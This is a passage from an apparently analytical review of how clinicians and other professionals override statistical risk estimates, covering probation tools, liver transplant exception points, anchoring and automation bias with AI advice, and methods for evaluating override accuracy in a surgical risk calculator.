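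Later advice on Static-99 allowed overrides of this kind, although the tool's original rules did not. When using the second instrument, the officer considers factors that the first leaves out, so double counting is less likely. The second instrument also limits the grounds for a change to factors that research has linked to reoffending.

A study that followed 768 sexual offenders for an average of seven years again found that professional overrides of Static-99 did not improve its accuracy. Adding scores from STABLE-2007, which covers psychological factors that can change, did improve prediction over the historical tools alone, but only among cases with complete information. The researchers took this as a sign that officers differ in how well they can assess such factors.

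A surgical version might require a frailty score before allowing an adjustment for frailty, and base the size of the adjustment on that score. It would still need testing, because the evidence on frailty scores is mixed.

### How far this carries to surgery

Surgeons may well know more about their patients than these officers knew about the people they supervised, because a surgeon examines the patient and will perform the operation. In SNAP-2, surgical teams' estimates added some predictive information to SORT, and the forensic results don't contradict that.

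The outcomes also differ. A new arrest depends on what someone does over two years and whether the police find out, while death within 30 days is hard to miscount and often follows from conditions a doctor can already see. Incentives differ too. An officer who leaves a man rated low risk will have to explain that decision if the man commits a serious crime, while raising the rating has few consequences for the officer. A surgeon who raises an estimate may talk a patient out of an operation that would have helped.

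The problem of step size carries over to surgery better than these other findings do, because it depends on arithmetic and not on who the assessor is. Among the matched federal cases, moving from low to low/moderate meant roughly three times the odds of a new arrest, and the officers' knowledge didn't justify a step that big. The step at SAS 2 for an average hemicolectomy patient is ninefold, so a surgeon could know much more than a probation officer and still raise the estimate too far.

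### Exception points for liver transplants

Transplant medicine has recorded overrides on a large scale. American hospitals rank patients waiting for a liver by their MELD score (Model for End-Stage Liver Disease), which uses blood tests to estimate the risk of dying within about three months. The tests understate the danger for some patients, such as those with a small liver cancer, who may have nearly normal results while the tumour grows towards the point where a transplant can no longer help.

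Such patients can receive exception points, which raise their priority above what their blood tests alone would give. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which runs the national system, gives a standard exception to patients who meet the criteria for one of nine diagnoses (OPTN, 2020). For anyone else, the hospital has to put the case to a review board. The network's guidance recommends extra points only for complications with adequate evidence of a higher risk of death.

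Until a national board took over in May 2019, regional boards made these decisions, and their practice varied. Among 88,981 adults listed between 2002 and 2010, the share with an exception for something other than liver cancer ranged from 3.7% in one region to 9.5% in another.

The size of the change is set relative to the median score at which patients in the area receive a transplant, not by an estimate of the individual patient's risk. OPTN (2017) proposed giving adults with standard exceptions a fixed score just below that median. The system adopted the median as its reference point in 2019, and from February 2020 it used the median within 250 nautical miles, as *Waitlist Outcomes for Exception Candidates Following the Implementation of MMaT/250 Score* describes. A score set this way gives the patient a realistic chance of a liver but doesn't predict death, although it is used in the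 ranking as if it did.

Ahn, Kwong and colleagues (2024), in *Association of Non-Standardized MELD Score Exceptions with Waitlist Mortality*, examined exceptions that fall outside the standard list. Of 60,322 adults listed between June 2016 and April 2022, 17% received at least one such exception. Their allocation scores averaged 23.9, compared with 11.9 from blood tests alone.

On the original MELD scale, 12 extra points corresponded to roughly three times the risk of death, but patients with exceptions were at no greater risk than others with the same blood results. Each exception point was associated with a 2% lower rate of death before transplant (confidence interval: 4% lower to no difference). The c-index, a version of the c-statistic that accounts for when people die, fell from 0.889 for the blood-test score to 0.857 with exceptions included.

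The loss of accuracy was larger among children. *The Accuracy of Nonstandardized MELD/PELD Score Exceptions* (2023) followed 2,026 children with chronic liver failure, 58% of whom received an exception. The c-index was 0.843 without the exceptions and 0.763 with them. Children whose priority score came from blood tests had nearly nine times the risk of death of children given the same score through an exception.

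That ninefold gap shows that the exceptions raised children's scores much too far. The doctors may still have been right that these children were in more danger than their blood tests suggested, because the gap comes from comparing them with children who had far worse results. The adult study, which compared patients with the same blood results, found no sign that doctors and review boards had picked out those at higher risk.

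This is less damning than it looks, because patients with exceptions tend to get a transplant sooner, so some may leave the list before they deteriorate. Doctors also sometimes request an exception to prevent a later harm, such as a cancer spreading, which a count of deaths on the waiting list will mostly miss. The exceptions may be defensible as decisions about who should get a transplant first, but they make the score a poorer guide to who is likely to die waiting.

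Keeping both scores has at least let officials correct the system. In 2005 they cut the standard award for liver cancer from 24 points to 22, because few of these patients were dropping off the list. Later studies found that even 22 points gave them too much priority. Once the national board took over, the share of adults with non-standard exceptions fell from 21.5% to 12.8%, but this drop doesn't show whether the remaining exceptions are better chosen.

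### Emergency triage

Triage software can leave a similar record. It suggests an urgency level for each patient arriving in an emergency department, and a nurse accepts or changes it. Among patients with the same suggested level, researchers can check whether those moved up by nurses needed intensive care more often than those left at that level. They can also check whether the patients moved up did as badly as those the software itself had put at the higher level. The choice of outcome matters a great deal. The Emergency Severity Index, a five-level scale common in American hospitals, separates its lower levels by how many tests and treatments the patient is likely to need. A nurse's level can influence what doctors order, so counting tests may make nurses' predictions look more accurate than they were.

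### Sales forecasts

Companies that forecast their sales have measured overrides better than medicine has. In *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four supply-chain companies, where planners see a computer's forecast and can change it before the sales figures come in. In three of the four companies, the changes improved accuracy on average. Large adjustments tended to help more, while small ones often reduced accuracy, probably because planners usually have a definite reason for a big change, such as a promotion that the computer's forecast leaves out. This doesn't contradict the earlier case for cautious adjustments, because many of the small changes may have had no information behind them. Reductions were much more likely to help than increases, which planners more often made in the wrong direction,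 apparently because they were optimistic about sales. A surgeon's hopes and fears may bias estimates in the other direction, so lowering a risk estimate isn't necessarily safer than raising it.

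## What biases enter when clinicians see and change an estimate?

The planners who overrode sales forecasts seem to have been swayed by hope. Other influences can draw clinicians who see and change a risk estimate towards the model's figure or away from it. Researchers have measured both effects in experiments, mostly with invented patients or tasks. They have much less evidence on how recent bad outcomes, the patient's background or the fear of blame affect clinicians' changes.

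### The pull of a number seen first

Anchoring is the tendency of a figure seen first to pull a person's own estimate towards it. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, use a common measure of the influence of advice:

influence = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose the frail 82-year-old's surgeon first puts her risk at 14%, then sees the calculator's 7% and settles on 10.5%. The surgeon has moved halfway to the calculator's figure, so the influence is 0.5. It would be 0 if the surgeon had stayed at 14% and 1 if the surgeon had moved to 7%.

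Sacks and colleagues (2016) tested the NSQIP calculator's influence in a randomised trial, *Impact of a Risk Calculator on Risk Perception and Surgical Decision Making*. They gave American surgeons four written cases in which the best treatment was uncertain. A randomly chosen group of 395 surgeons also saw the calculator's estimate of the risk of operating, and the other 384 did not. The table shows each group's average estimate, with the standard deviation in brackets.

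| Case | Calculator | Surgeons who did not see it | Surgeons who saw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of blood supply to the bowel | 25% | 64.6% (23.2) | 43.7% (20.2) |
| Bleeding in the digestive tract | 38% | 53.4% (24.1) | 47.7% (17.4) |
| Small bowel obstruction | 14% | 17.5% (14.9) | 13.6% (10.6) |
| Appendicitis | 5% | 24.4% (21.8) | 13.4% (15.2) |

Seeing the calculator's estimate closed 57% of the gap between that estimate and the surgeons' average for appendicitis, 53% for loss of blood supply, 37% for bleeding and 100% for bowel obstruction. The surgeons also disagreed less with one another, though they still disagreed a lot, with a standard deviation of 15 points around an average of 13.4%.

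Surgeons may be right to move their estimates towards the calculator's. The calculator draws on millions of operations, and a surgeon who would have guessed 24% for a patient whose calculated risk is 5% probably should lower the estimate. The patients were invented, so no outcomes could show whose estimates were better. Anchoring does harm when a surgeon has information the calculator lacks and discounts some of it. The 82-year-old's true risk was 14%, so her surgeon's first estimate was right and the compromise of 10.5% was worse.

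Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy*, found a similar pull among 51 American cancer doctors. The doctors estimated how long three invented patients with advanced lung cancer would live, read one sentence presented as an algorithm's output, and estimated again. An estimate counted as accurate if it was within 33% of a benchmark based on a published prognostic index. The share of accurate estimates rose from 54.9% to 75.8%.

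However, the researchers had built the algorithm's figures around the same benchmark. When the benchmark was 21 months, the doctors read that the patient would live 18 to 24 months. The trial therefore shows that doctors moved their estimates towards a number they were shown, and they might have moved just as far towards a wrong one. Accuracy rose by 27 points when the advice gave a range in months, but by 2 points (95% confidence interval −11 to 15) when it only compared the patient's prognosis with that of the doctor's other patients.

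A clinician's opinion can also anchor the tool. In *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), some doctors consulted an AI before making their own diagnoses and others afterwards. In a random sample of 58 cases, the AI's answer included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor went first, but only 3% of the time when the AI did. A second opinion from such a tool may therefore partly repeat the doctor's own. The NSQIP calculator mostly avoids this problem, because the only opinion a surgeon gives it before seeing the estimates is the ASA class.

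### Estimates move but decisions mostly don't

Seeing the calculator did not make surgeons any more or less willing to operate. Sacks and colleagues asked surgeons to rate on a five-point scale how likely they were to recommend an operation, and the average was 3.7 both for those who saw the calculator and for those who did not. Parikh and colleagues similarly found that, after reading the algorithm's sentence, doctors changed 0.7% of their recommendations on palliative care and 1.3% of those on advance care planning, which means discussing a patient's wishes for later treatment. In a 2023 experiment described in UroToday's *The Effect of Visual and Numeric Risk Information on Surgeon Behavior*, urologists agreed more closely about risk after seeing the data but gave much the same recommendations.

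This is puzzling because surgeons' perceptions of risk correlate with their decisions. In *Surgeon perception of risk and benefit in the decision to operate* (2016), differences in how surgeons saw the risks and benefits explained 39% of the variation in their decisions across four written cases. But those perceptions included the risk of not operating, and surgeons who thought that risk was high were much more likely to operate. The NSQIP calculator estimates only the risks of the operation. Surgeons may also judge an operation safer because they have already decided to perform it.

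*Gist overrides numeric risk perception in surgical decision-making* proposes another explanation in its title. Surgeons may act on a general sense that an operation is dangerous or safe, and a change from 24% to 13% may not alter that sense.

If surgeons' decisions depend so little on the estimate, a biased adjustment may do most of its harm by misleading patients and hospitals. Patients hear the adjusted figure when deciding whether to consent, and hospitals may use it to allocate critical care beds.

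### Failing to override a wrong answer

Over-reliance, also called automation bias, is accepting a tool's output despite good reason to reject it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks, after seeing a rating that they believed an AI had suggested. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which established trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

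| Readers | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggested category was wrong, readers should have overridden it, but even the most experienced rated no more than half of these images correctly.

Training does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial run in Pakistan in 2025, in which 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six invented cases. They could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six suggestions. These doctors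 scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, the loss in those cases was about 28 points. The age of ChatGPT-4o matters little here because the researchers wrote the errors themselves.

Both experiments compare wrong advice with right advice, so part of each gap is help that doctors missed, not harm from the tool. Comparisons with unaided performance separate the two, and they show that wrong advice does some harm. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), a review of medical education, cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice pushed accuracy significantly below its starting level.

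Showing clinicians an AI's reasoning seems to offer little protection against its bias. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports on a study in which clinicians in 13 American states judged whether patients' acute respiratory failure came from pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some of the AI predictions they saw were systematically biased, and the report says that explanations did not stop clinicians from being misled. Warnings may work better. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (2026) describes three experiments with a fictitious AI and invented diseases, in which telling people that the AI could be wrong reduced how much of its bias they took on.

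Festor and colleagues found more vigilance in a setting closer to real work. They had 38 intensive care doctors treat a mannequin with sepsis in a simulated ward. The doctors chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, saw an AI's recommended doses, and were then free to revise their own. They also had to decide whether to stop the AI's doses if a machine were about to give them automatically. They stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations. (The 92% in the paper's abstract also counts doctors who only asked for a senior opinion.)

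These doctors chose their own doses before seeing the advice, and the unsafe advice consisted of extreme doses. Even with such obvious errors, they did not investigate much. They looked at unsafe advice 37% more often than at safe advice, but they did not look back at the patient's chart or monitor more often. Nor did they close a significantly smaller share of the gap between their own dose and the advised one when the advice was unsafe. A risk estimate that is wrong by half is harder to spot than an extreme dose, since 7% looks as reasonable as 14%.

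### Rejecting a model that errs

The same doctors would have stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. If 2% of a real tool's recommendations were unsafe and doctors behaved as they did in the simulation, then of every 1,000 recommendations they would stop about 17 of the 20 unsafe ones and about 284 of the 980 safe ones. Roughly 19 of every 20 interventions would therefore be against safe advice. Not all of these would be mistakes, because a safe dose isn't always the best one. But the share of overrides that are against safe advice will rise as a tool's unsafe recommendations become rarer.

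People can also abandon a model altogether. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) describes experiments the three had published a year earlier, in which people chose between an algorithm's forecasts and a human's. Most people who had not seen the algorithm perform chose it. Those who had seen it make errors were much more likely to choose the human, even when they had also seen the algorithm outperform the human.

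Other research fits the first half of that result. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports six experiments in which lay people gave more weight to advice when they believed it came from an algorithm. Doctors may be harder to persuade. A 2026 article in Medical Economics reports that roughly 75% of studies find algorithm aversion, with the strongest effects among highly trained experts such as physicians. However, the article is a trade publication's summary of other people's research.

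Surgical risk models are especially likely to provoke this reaction because even a perfect one will often look wrong. If a calculator correctly estimates a 2% risk of death for each of 50 patients, at least one of them will probably die, and the surgeon may remember the estimate as meaning the operation was safe.

### A little control for a little accuracy

Dietvorst and colleagues then tested whether people would accept an imperfect model if they could change its forecasts. Participants predicted high school students' percentile ranks on a mathematics test from nine facts about each student, and could earn a bonus for accuracy. A statistical model used the same nine facts, and participants knew that it was wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average. Before starting, they chose between relying on the model and relying only on themselves. The table shows how many chose the model.

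| What participants could do to the model's forecasts | Study 1 (288 people) | Study 2 (816 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32% | 47% |
| Move each one by up to 10 percentiles | 76% | 71% |
| Move each one by up to 5 | – | 71% |
| Move each one by up to 2 | – | 68% |
| Replace 10 of the 20 | 73% | – |

(A further group in Study 1 saw the model's forecasts and could use them freely, so its members had no such choice to make.)

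Almost as many people chose to use the model when they could move its forecasts by only 2 percentiles, about a ninth of its average error, as when they could move them by 10. People who could adjust the model made smaller errors on average than people who couldn't, because more of them used it, not because their adjustments improved its forecasts.

A third study, of 818 people, had two rounds. In the first, some participants had to accept the model's forecasts and others could adjust them. After learning how well the forecasts had done, all participants chose a method for the second round. Of those who had been able to adjust, 30% chose to use the model without changes, compared with 12% of those who had not. Adjusting seems to have increased people's respect for the model, though those who could not adjust had made no forecasts of their own and so had not seen how badly they might do.

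The second round gives a rough idea of how control over the estimate affects accuracy. The average error was 18.2 percentiles for people who used the model unchanged, 17.9 for those who could adjust it by up to 10 percentiles, 20.3 for those who could adjust it freely, and 24.5 for those who used only their own judgement. People chose their own method, so these groups may have differed in other ways.

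The argument for allowing overrides is that a slightly worse model that people use can beat a better one that they ignore. If a share u of people use the model, then

average error = u × (error with the model) + (1 − u) × (error without it)

With a fixed model, 32% uptake and the errors above, the average error is 0.32 × 18.2 + 0.68 × 24.5, or 22.5 percentiles. If allowing adjustments raises uptake to 76%, the average stays below 22.5 as long as the adjusted forecasts are wrong by less than about 21.8 percentiles, a fifth more than the model's own error. Forecasts with unlimited adjustment were wrong by 20.3 percentiles, so allowing even those would have lowered the average error.

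Letting people adjust a model so that they will use it could fail in a surgical clinic. For this to work, the model must be much more accurate than the unaided person, and in SNAP-2 surgical teams ranked patients about as well as SORT did. Persuading a team to use the model would then improve accuracy much less than persuading a student to use a test-score formula, so bad adjustments could more easily cancel the improvement.

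The argument that an adjustment button encourages use also depends on clinicians avoiding the calculator because they can't change its output. Participants who chose the fixed model had to stake their bonus on it, but surgeons don't have to commit to the calculator's figure. A surgeon who thinks 7% is too low can tell the patient that the real risk is probably higher. Surgeons may also not use the calculator for other reasons, such as lack of time, which an adjustment button wouldn't address. The button is also on the results screen, so only people already using the calculator will see it.

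The adjustments must also be small. For the average hemicolectomy patient, the smallest step on the NSQIP calculator multiplies the estimated risk of death by eight. A calculator based on Dietvorst and colleagues' evidence would offer a step of something like 1.2% to 1.5%, which might satisfy clinicians' wish for control with almost no loss of accuracy.

But a surgeon with important information that the model lacks needs to be able to make a larger adjustment. A limit of a few tenths of a point would make the override nearly harmless, but also nearly useless for the frail 82-year-old. The participants in these studies had no such information, and Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that tight limits may not help forecasters who do. They also call for tests with professional forecasters, since their own participants were students and online workers.

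### Experience and recent deaths

In the mammography study, experience partly protected radiologists from wrong suggestions. Among the intensive care doctors, those with less than five years in the specialty stopped 79% of the unsafe recommendations and the others stopped 83%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the junior doctors asked for a second opinion 70% of the time, compared with 28% for the senior ones. A tool that lets clinicians flag an estimate for a colleague might therefore suit junior staff better than one that only lets them change it.

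A recent bad outcome may also affect a surgeon's next estimates, since vivid events come to mind easily, but nobody can check this without records of real adjustments. A reasonable reaction would be small. If a surgeon has lost 6 of 500 hemicolectomy patients, one more death raises the death rate from 1.2% to 1.4% (7 of 501). But if that death leads the surgeon to choose SAS 2 for the next similar patient, the estimate rises to 9.6%.

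Several deaths close together are different, because they may reveal a problem at the hospital that a national model can't detect. They are a reason to raise the estimates for all of the hospital's patients, not just the next one.

### Differences between groups of patients

Assessors in Ontario overrode offenders' risk levels at different rates depending on gender and race. It is unknown whether surgeons do the same with the NSQIP adjustment.

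The closest medical evidence concerns advice from an AI rather than adjustments to a risk estimate. Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, showed 50 American doctors a video of a patient with chest pain, played by either a white man or a Black woman. The doctors answered questions about the patient's risk and treatment, then saw GPT-4's recommendations and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 47% to 65% for the man and from 63% to 80% for the woman. Seeing the advice did not widen the gap in accuracy between the two patients, though a trial with 50 doctors and one kind of complaint could miss a modest effect.

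If one group of patients has more frailty that the calculator misses, surgeons should raise more of that group's estimates, so unequal rates of adjustment would not prove bias. Bias could enter if surgeons notice the same frailty more often in some patients than in others. A surgeon who speaks to a patient through an interpreter, for instance, may hear less about how the patient manages at home, though this is conjecture.

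Two hypothetical groups each have 1,000 hemicolectomy patients, an estimated risk of 1.2% and 12 deaths. In each group, 100 patients are frail enough to have a true risk of 9.6%. Surgeons recognise 80 of these frail patients in the first group and 40 in the second, and choose SAS 2 for each one they recognise.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Frail patients whose estimate is raised | 80 | 40 |
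| Frail patients left at 1.2% | 20 | 60 |
| Deaths predicted | 18.7 | 15.4 |
| Deaths observed | 12 | 12 |

Three times as many frail patients in the second group as in the first go into surgery with an estimate that is far too low. The second group's predicted total is still closer to the actual total, because the adjustment can only raise an estimate and surgeons used it less in that group. Someone comparing only the totals would conclude that the tool worked better for the second group.

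### Blame, persuasion and hospital ratings

A surgeon may have reasons to report a different risk from the one he or she believes. If a patient dies after a low estimate, the family may feel misled, whereas a high estimate on record shows that the surgeon gave a warning. Few people will complain about a high estimate if the patient survives.

Suppose that a death without a raised estimate costs the surgeon L in blame, and that raising the estimate of a patient who then survives costs K. A surgeon who thinks the risk of death is p, and who cares only about blame, will raise the estimate if

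p × L > (1 − p) × K

which is the same as p > K / (K + L). If L is 50 times K, the surgeon will choose SAS 2 for anyone whose risk seems to be above 2%. For the average hemicolectomy patient, that setting improves the Brier score only if the real risk is above 5.4%. Patients between 2% and 5.4% would get a less accurate estimate from a surgeon who had judged their risk correctly. The two thresholds coincide when L is about 18 times K, and any greater fear of blame leads to too many adjustments.

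How strongly surgeons feel this pressure is unknown. Overestimates alone are not evidence of it, because they also occur without it. Surgical teams in SNAP-2 predicted too many deaths, but so did SORT, a statistical model. In the trial by Sacks and colleagues, surgeons who had not seen the calculator gave estimates well above its figures, even though the patients were hypothetical and the surgeons risked no blame from families.

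Other motives push the estimate down. A surgeon keen to operate can leave the setting at 1 despite having doubts, and the record will look the same as if the surgeon had none. Emergency surgeons have described using calculators as leverage after they had decided what to do, so a wish to persuade may affect the setting as much as a fear of blame.

Surgeons almost certainly cannot improve their hospital's NSQIP rating by adjusting risk estimates upward, even though the ratings allow for more deaths at hospitals whose patients appear sicker. *Optimizing ACS NSQIP modeling for evaluation of surgical quality and risk* (2013) explains that the programme calculates its hospital comparisons from detailed clinical data that hospitals submit under standard definitions, and the American College of Surgeons says its reports come directly from patient records. The College does not seem to state outright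 that it excludes surgeons' adjusted risks, but there is no apparent way for them to enter the ratings.

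## How should a tool that allows overrides be evaluated?

A hospital can learn whether its surgeons' overrides help only if it keeps the risk estimates from before and after each override and compares them with actual deaths and complications. Even then, accurate adjustments can look wrong, because patients who seem at high risk may get extra care or not have the operation.

### What to record

For every patient whom a surgeon considers for an operation, staff should record four things in this order:

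1. the surgeon's own estimate, before the surgeon sees the model's
2. the model's estimate, and which version of the model produced it
3. the adjusted estimate, and the setting the surgeon chose
4. the surgeon's reason for changing the estimate or leaving it alone

Recording each estimate as a percentage is better than recording it as a range. In SNAP-2, teams chose from six ranges, so Wong and colleagues had to treat each answer as the midpoint of its range to check calibration. A team that chose 10.1% to 50% therefore counted as predicting about 30%, whether it thought the risk was 12% or 45%.

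Staff need to see the surgeon's adjustment setting as well as the final risk estimate. If the NSQIP calculator raises estimates to a fixed value, choosing SAS 2 for a patient whose estimated risk is already 20% changes nothing, and anyone who sees only the final estimate would think the surgeon agreed with the model. Surgeons should also have to select "no change" themselves, because a setting left at 1 could mean either that they agreed with the model or that they were in a hurry.

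Recording the reason for an override helps to reveal double counting. A surgeon who writes "poor general health" may be adjusting for something the ASA class already covers. But a recorded reason can miss what influenced the decision, because people don't always know what influenced them. Alur and colleagues cite a study in which judges gave juveniles longer sentences after unexpected losses by the Louisiana State University football team.

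With the NSQIP calculator, staff would have to do all this by hand, because the ACS terms of use prohibit automation. SORT would be easier to study because its equation is public, so a hospital could calculate the estimates in its own database.

### Comparing four sets of estimates

Researchers can then compare the model's estimates, the surgeons' own, the adjusted ones and those of a combined model, all on the same patients. They should fit the combined model to earlier patients and test it on later ones.

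The table uses the same 10,000 hemicolectomy patients with an estimated risk of 1.2%. Surgeons raised the estimates for 1,000 of them to 9.6%, and 30 of those patients died, as did 90 of the other 9,000. The table also relies on the assumptions that the surgeons' own estimates were 8% for the 1,000 and 2% for everyone else, and that the combined model had learned the right weights.

| Estimates | The 1,000 adjusted patients | The other 9,000 | Deaths predicted (120 observed) | Brier score, everyone | Brier score, adjusted patients |
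|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 1.2% | 1.2% | 120 | 0.0119 | 0.0294 |
| Surgeons alone | 8% | 2% | 260 | 0.0122 | 0.0316 |
| Adjusted | 9.6% | 1.2% | 204 | 0.0123 | 0.0335 |
| Combined | 3% | 1% | 120 | 0.0118 | 0.0291 |

Across all patients, the adjustment worsens the Brier score by only 3%, because nine in ten estimates stay the same. Among adjusted patients, it worsens the score by 14%, which is much easier to see. Researchers still need the results for everyone, because an analysis of only the adjusted patients would leave out the other 9,000, who kept an estimate of 1.2% when only 1% of them died.

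As with probation officers' overrides, the c-statistic is little use within the adjusted group, because it can fall even when the changes were right.

### A regression for the size of the adjustment

Comparing scores shows whether the adjustments helped. A logistic regression can also show whether surgeons moved the estimates too far:

logit P(y) = α + β × logit(p) + γ × adjustment

Here P(y) is the probability of the outcome and p is the model's estimate. The adjustment is the surgeon's change on the logit scale, logit(adjusted estimate) − logit(p), which is zero if the surgeon left the estimate unchanged. If the model is well calibrated, α is 0, β is 1, and γ is the share of the built-in shift that the outcomes justify.

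| γ | What it means |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | The shift is in the right direction but too small |
| About 1 | The shift is the right size |
| Between 0 and 1 | The shift is in the right direction but too large |
| About 0 | The shift is groundless |
| Below 0 | The shift is in the wrong direction |

For the average hemicolectomy patient, SAS 2 raises the logit by 2.17, which multiplies the odds of death by nearly nine. In the example, 3% of the adjusted patients died and 1% of the others, a difference of 1.12 on the logit scale, or roughly triple the odds. So γ is 1.12/2.17, or 0.52, and the surgeons' knowledge justified about half of the shift. All these patients started at the same estimate, so β can't be estimated and the calculation sets it to 1. The regression also gives an α of −0.18, which lowers the estimate for unadjusted patients from 1.2% to 1%, a correction that the NSQIP calculator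 can't make.

A γ above zero is therefore not enough to justify offering the adjustment. With α at 0 and β at 1, the smaller NSQIP adjustment improves the Brier score for the average patient only if γ is above about 0.71, which corresponds to the break-even death rate of 5.4%. Surgeons with a γ of 0.52 identify real differences in risk that the calculator misses, but their adjustments still make the estimates worse.

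Researchers should keep α and β in the equation even if they care only about γ. Without α, surgeons could get credit for insight when they had only corrected model estimates that were generally too low. Researchers should also report the confidence interval for γ. An estimate of 0.1 with an interval from −0.6 to 0.8 doesn't show that the adjustments are groundless, since they could still be nearly the right size.

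A variant of the regression uses the setting itself instead of the change in the estimate, with separate coefficients for SAS 2 and SAS 3. It would show whether patients whom surgeons call "significantly higher" risk do worse than those they call "somewhat higher". It would also count the opinion of a surgeon who chose SAS 2 for a patient already at 20%.

A positive γ shows that the adjustments add information to one model's estimates, but that could happen because the model makes poor use of its own inputs. As Alur and colleagues point out, ExpertTest can test whether judgement adds information to that model, by pairing patients on the model's estimate, or to any model built on the patients' recorded facts, by pairing them on those facts.

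### Whether the changes affect decisions

An error in an estimate matters most when it moves a patient across the threshold for a decision. Decision-curve analysis measures this. At a threshold t, everyone with an estimate of t or more counts as high-risk, and

net benefit = (high-risk patients who die)/N − (high-risk patients who survive)/N × t/(1 − t)

where N is the total number of patients. The last term sets the price of a false alarm. A hospital that books a critical care bed for anyone with a risk of 5% or more accepts up to 19 beds for survivors for each bed that goes to a patient who would die, so each false alarm costs 1/19 of a correct one.

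In the hemicolectomy example, the model puts nobody above 5%, so its net benefit is zero. The adjusted estimates put 1,000 patients above 5%, of whom 30 die. The net benefit per 10,000 patients is then 30 − 970/19, or about −21, so the hospital would do better to book no beds. At a threshold of 2%, each false alarm would count as 1/49, and the net benefit would be 30 − 970/49, or about +10. The combined model also puts these patients above 2%, so it would have the same net benefit of +10 at that threshold. At 5%, its net benefit would be zero.

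The oversized adjustment is therefore harmless when the decision threshold is between 1.2% and 3%, but harmful when it is between 3% and 9.6%. Researchers should plot net benefit across all the thresholds hospitals might use. A model with good discrimination can still have a negative net benefit. Wong and colleagues found that two established surgical models, P-POSSUM and the Surgical Risk Scale, ranked patients well but had negative net benefits at thresholds above about 10%.

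### Results by clinician and patient group

An average γ could combine surgeons who judge well with others who guess, but few surgeons will adjust enough estimates for a reliable individual γ. A multilevel regression estimates a γ for each surgeon and pulls it towards the average, most strongly for surgeons with few adjustments. It can also compare larger groups, such as trainees and fully qualified surgeons.

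To check whether surgeons' adjustments serve some patient groups worse than others, researchers should look at the patients whose estimates surgeons left alone. In the earlier example of two equally frail groups, surgeons recognised 80 of the 100 frail patients in the first and 40 in the second, yet the predicted total was closer to the truth for the second group. Among unadjusted patients, however, the death rate would be 0.47% in the first group and 0.85% in the second, although the model gave them all 1.2%.

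### How many patients a study needs

Suppose that surgeons are exactly right and 9.6% of the patients they move to SAS 2 would die. A study has to distinguish that rate from the break-even rate of 5.4%. For the usual 80% power and a two-sided significance level of 5%, the number of adjusted patients is

n = [1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

With p₀ = 0.054 and p₁ = 0.096, this is (0.443 + 0.247)²/0.042², or about 270 adjusted estimates. If surgeons adjust one estimate in twenty, the study needs 5,400 operations, which would take 54 surgeons two years if each did 50 hemicolectomies a year.

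The same formula gives the numbers for other outcomes, again assuming that the adjusted estimate is right and that patients start at the average risk.

| Outcome | Break-even rate | Rate if SAS 2 is right | Adjusted patients needed | Operations, if surgeons adjust 1 in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 5.4% | 9.6% | 270 | 5,400 |
| Any morbidity | 28.2% | 34.3% | 440 | 8,800 |
| Surgical site infection | 15.0% | 17.6% | 1,540 | 30,800 |

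Death needs the smallest study here, although rare outcomes usually need larger ones. The NSQIP step for death is so large that even a modest study could show whether it is right.

Showing that the adjustment does harm can take longer. If the true death rate among adjusted patients were 3%, researchers would need about 600 of them, from about 12,000 operations, to distinguish it from 5.4%. All these figures are minimums, because patients of the same surgeon tend to have similar results and each one adds less information than a patient of a different surgeon would.

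### When extra care makes a good estimate look wrong

Surgeons often take extra precautions with patients who worry them, such as booking a critical care bed, and these precautions can make an accurate risk estimate look wrong.

Suppose surgeons raise the estimated risk of death to 9.6% for 1,000 patients, 96 of whom would die with ordinary care. If extra care prevents half of those deaths, 48 patients die. Because 48 is below the break-even number of 54, the adjustments will appear in the analysis to have made the estimates worse, even though the surgeons judged the risk correctly and saved 48 people.

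Extra care would have to prevent about 44% of the deaths to reverse the study's conclusion like this, which may be more than it usually achieves. A smaller effect would still mean the study needs many more patients. If extra care prevents a quarter of the deaths, the death rate falls to 7.2%, and distinguishing that from 5.4% takes about 1,350 patients with adjusted estimates instead of 270.

Whether this counts as a distortion depends on what the estimate is for. A patient deciding whether to consent wants to know the risk with the care they will actually get, so 4.8% is the right answer and 9.6% is too high. A manager deciding who needs a critical care bed wants to know the risk without one. Researchers should say which risk they are testing. The model's 1.2% is closer to the risk with usual care, since it comes from past patients, some of whom got extra care because their surgeons were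 worried.

Recording who received extra care helps only a little, because hospitals give critical care beds to the patients who seem sickest. If researchers compared patients whose risk estimates were adjusted and who got a bed with those who didn't get one, the bed might appear to do nothing or even to cause harm.

### Patients who never have the operation

Surgeons also turn some patients down, and nobody can observe how those patients would have fared in surgery.

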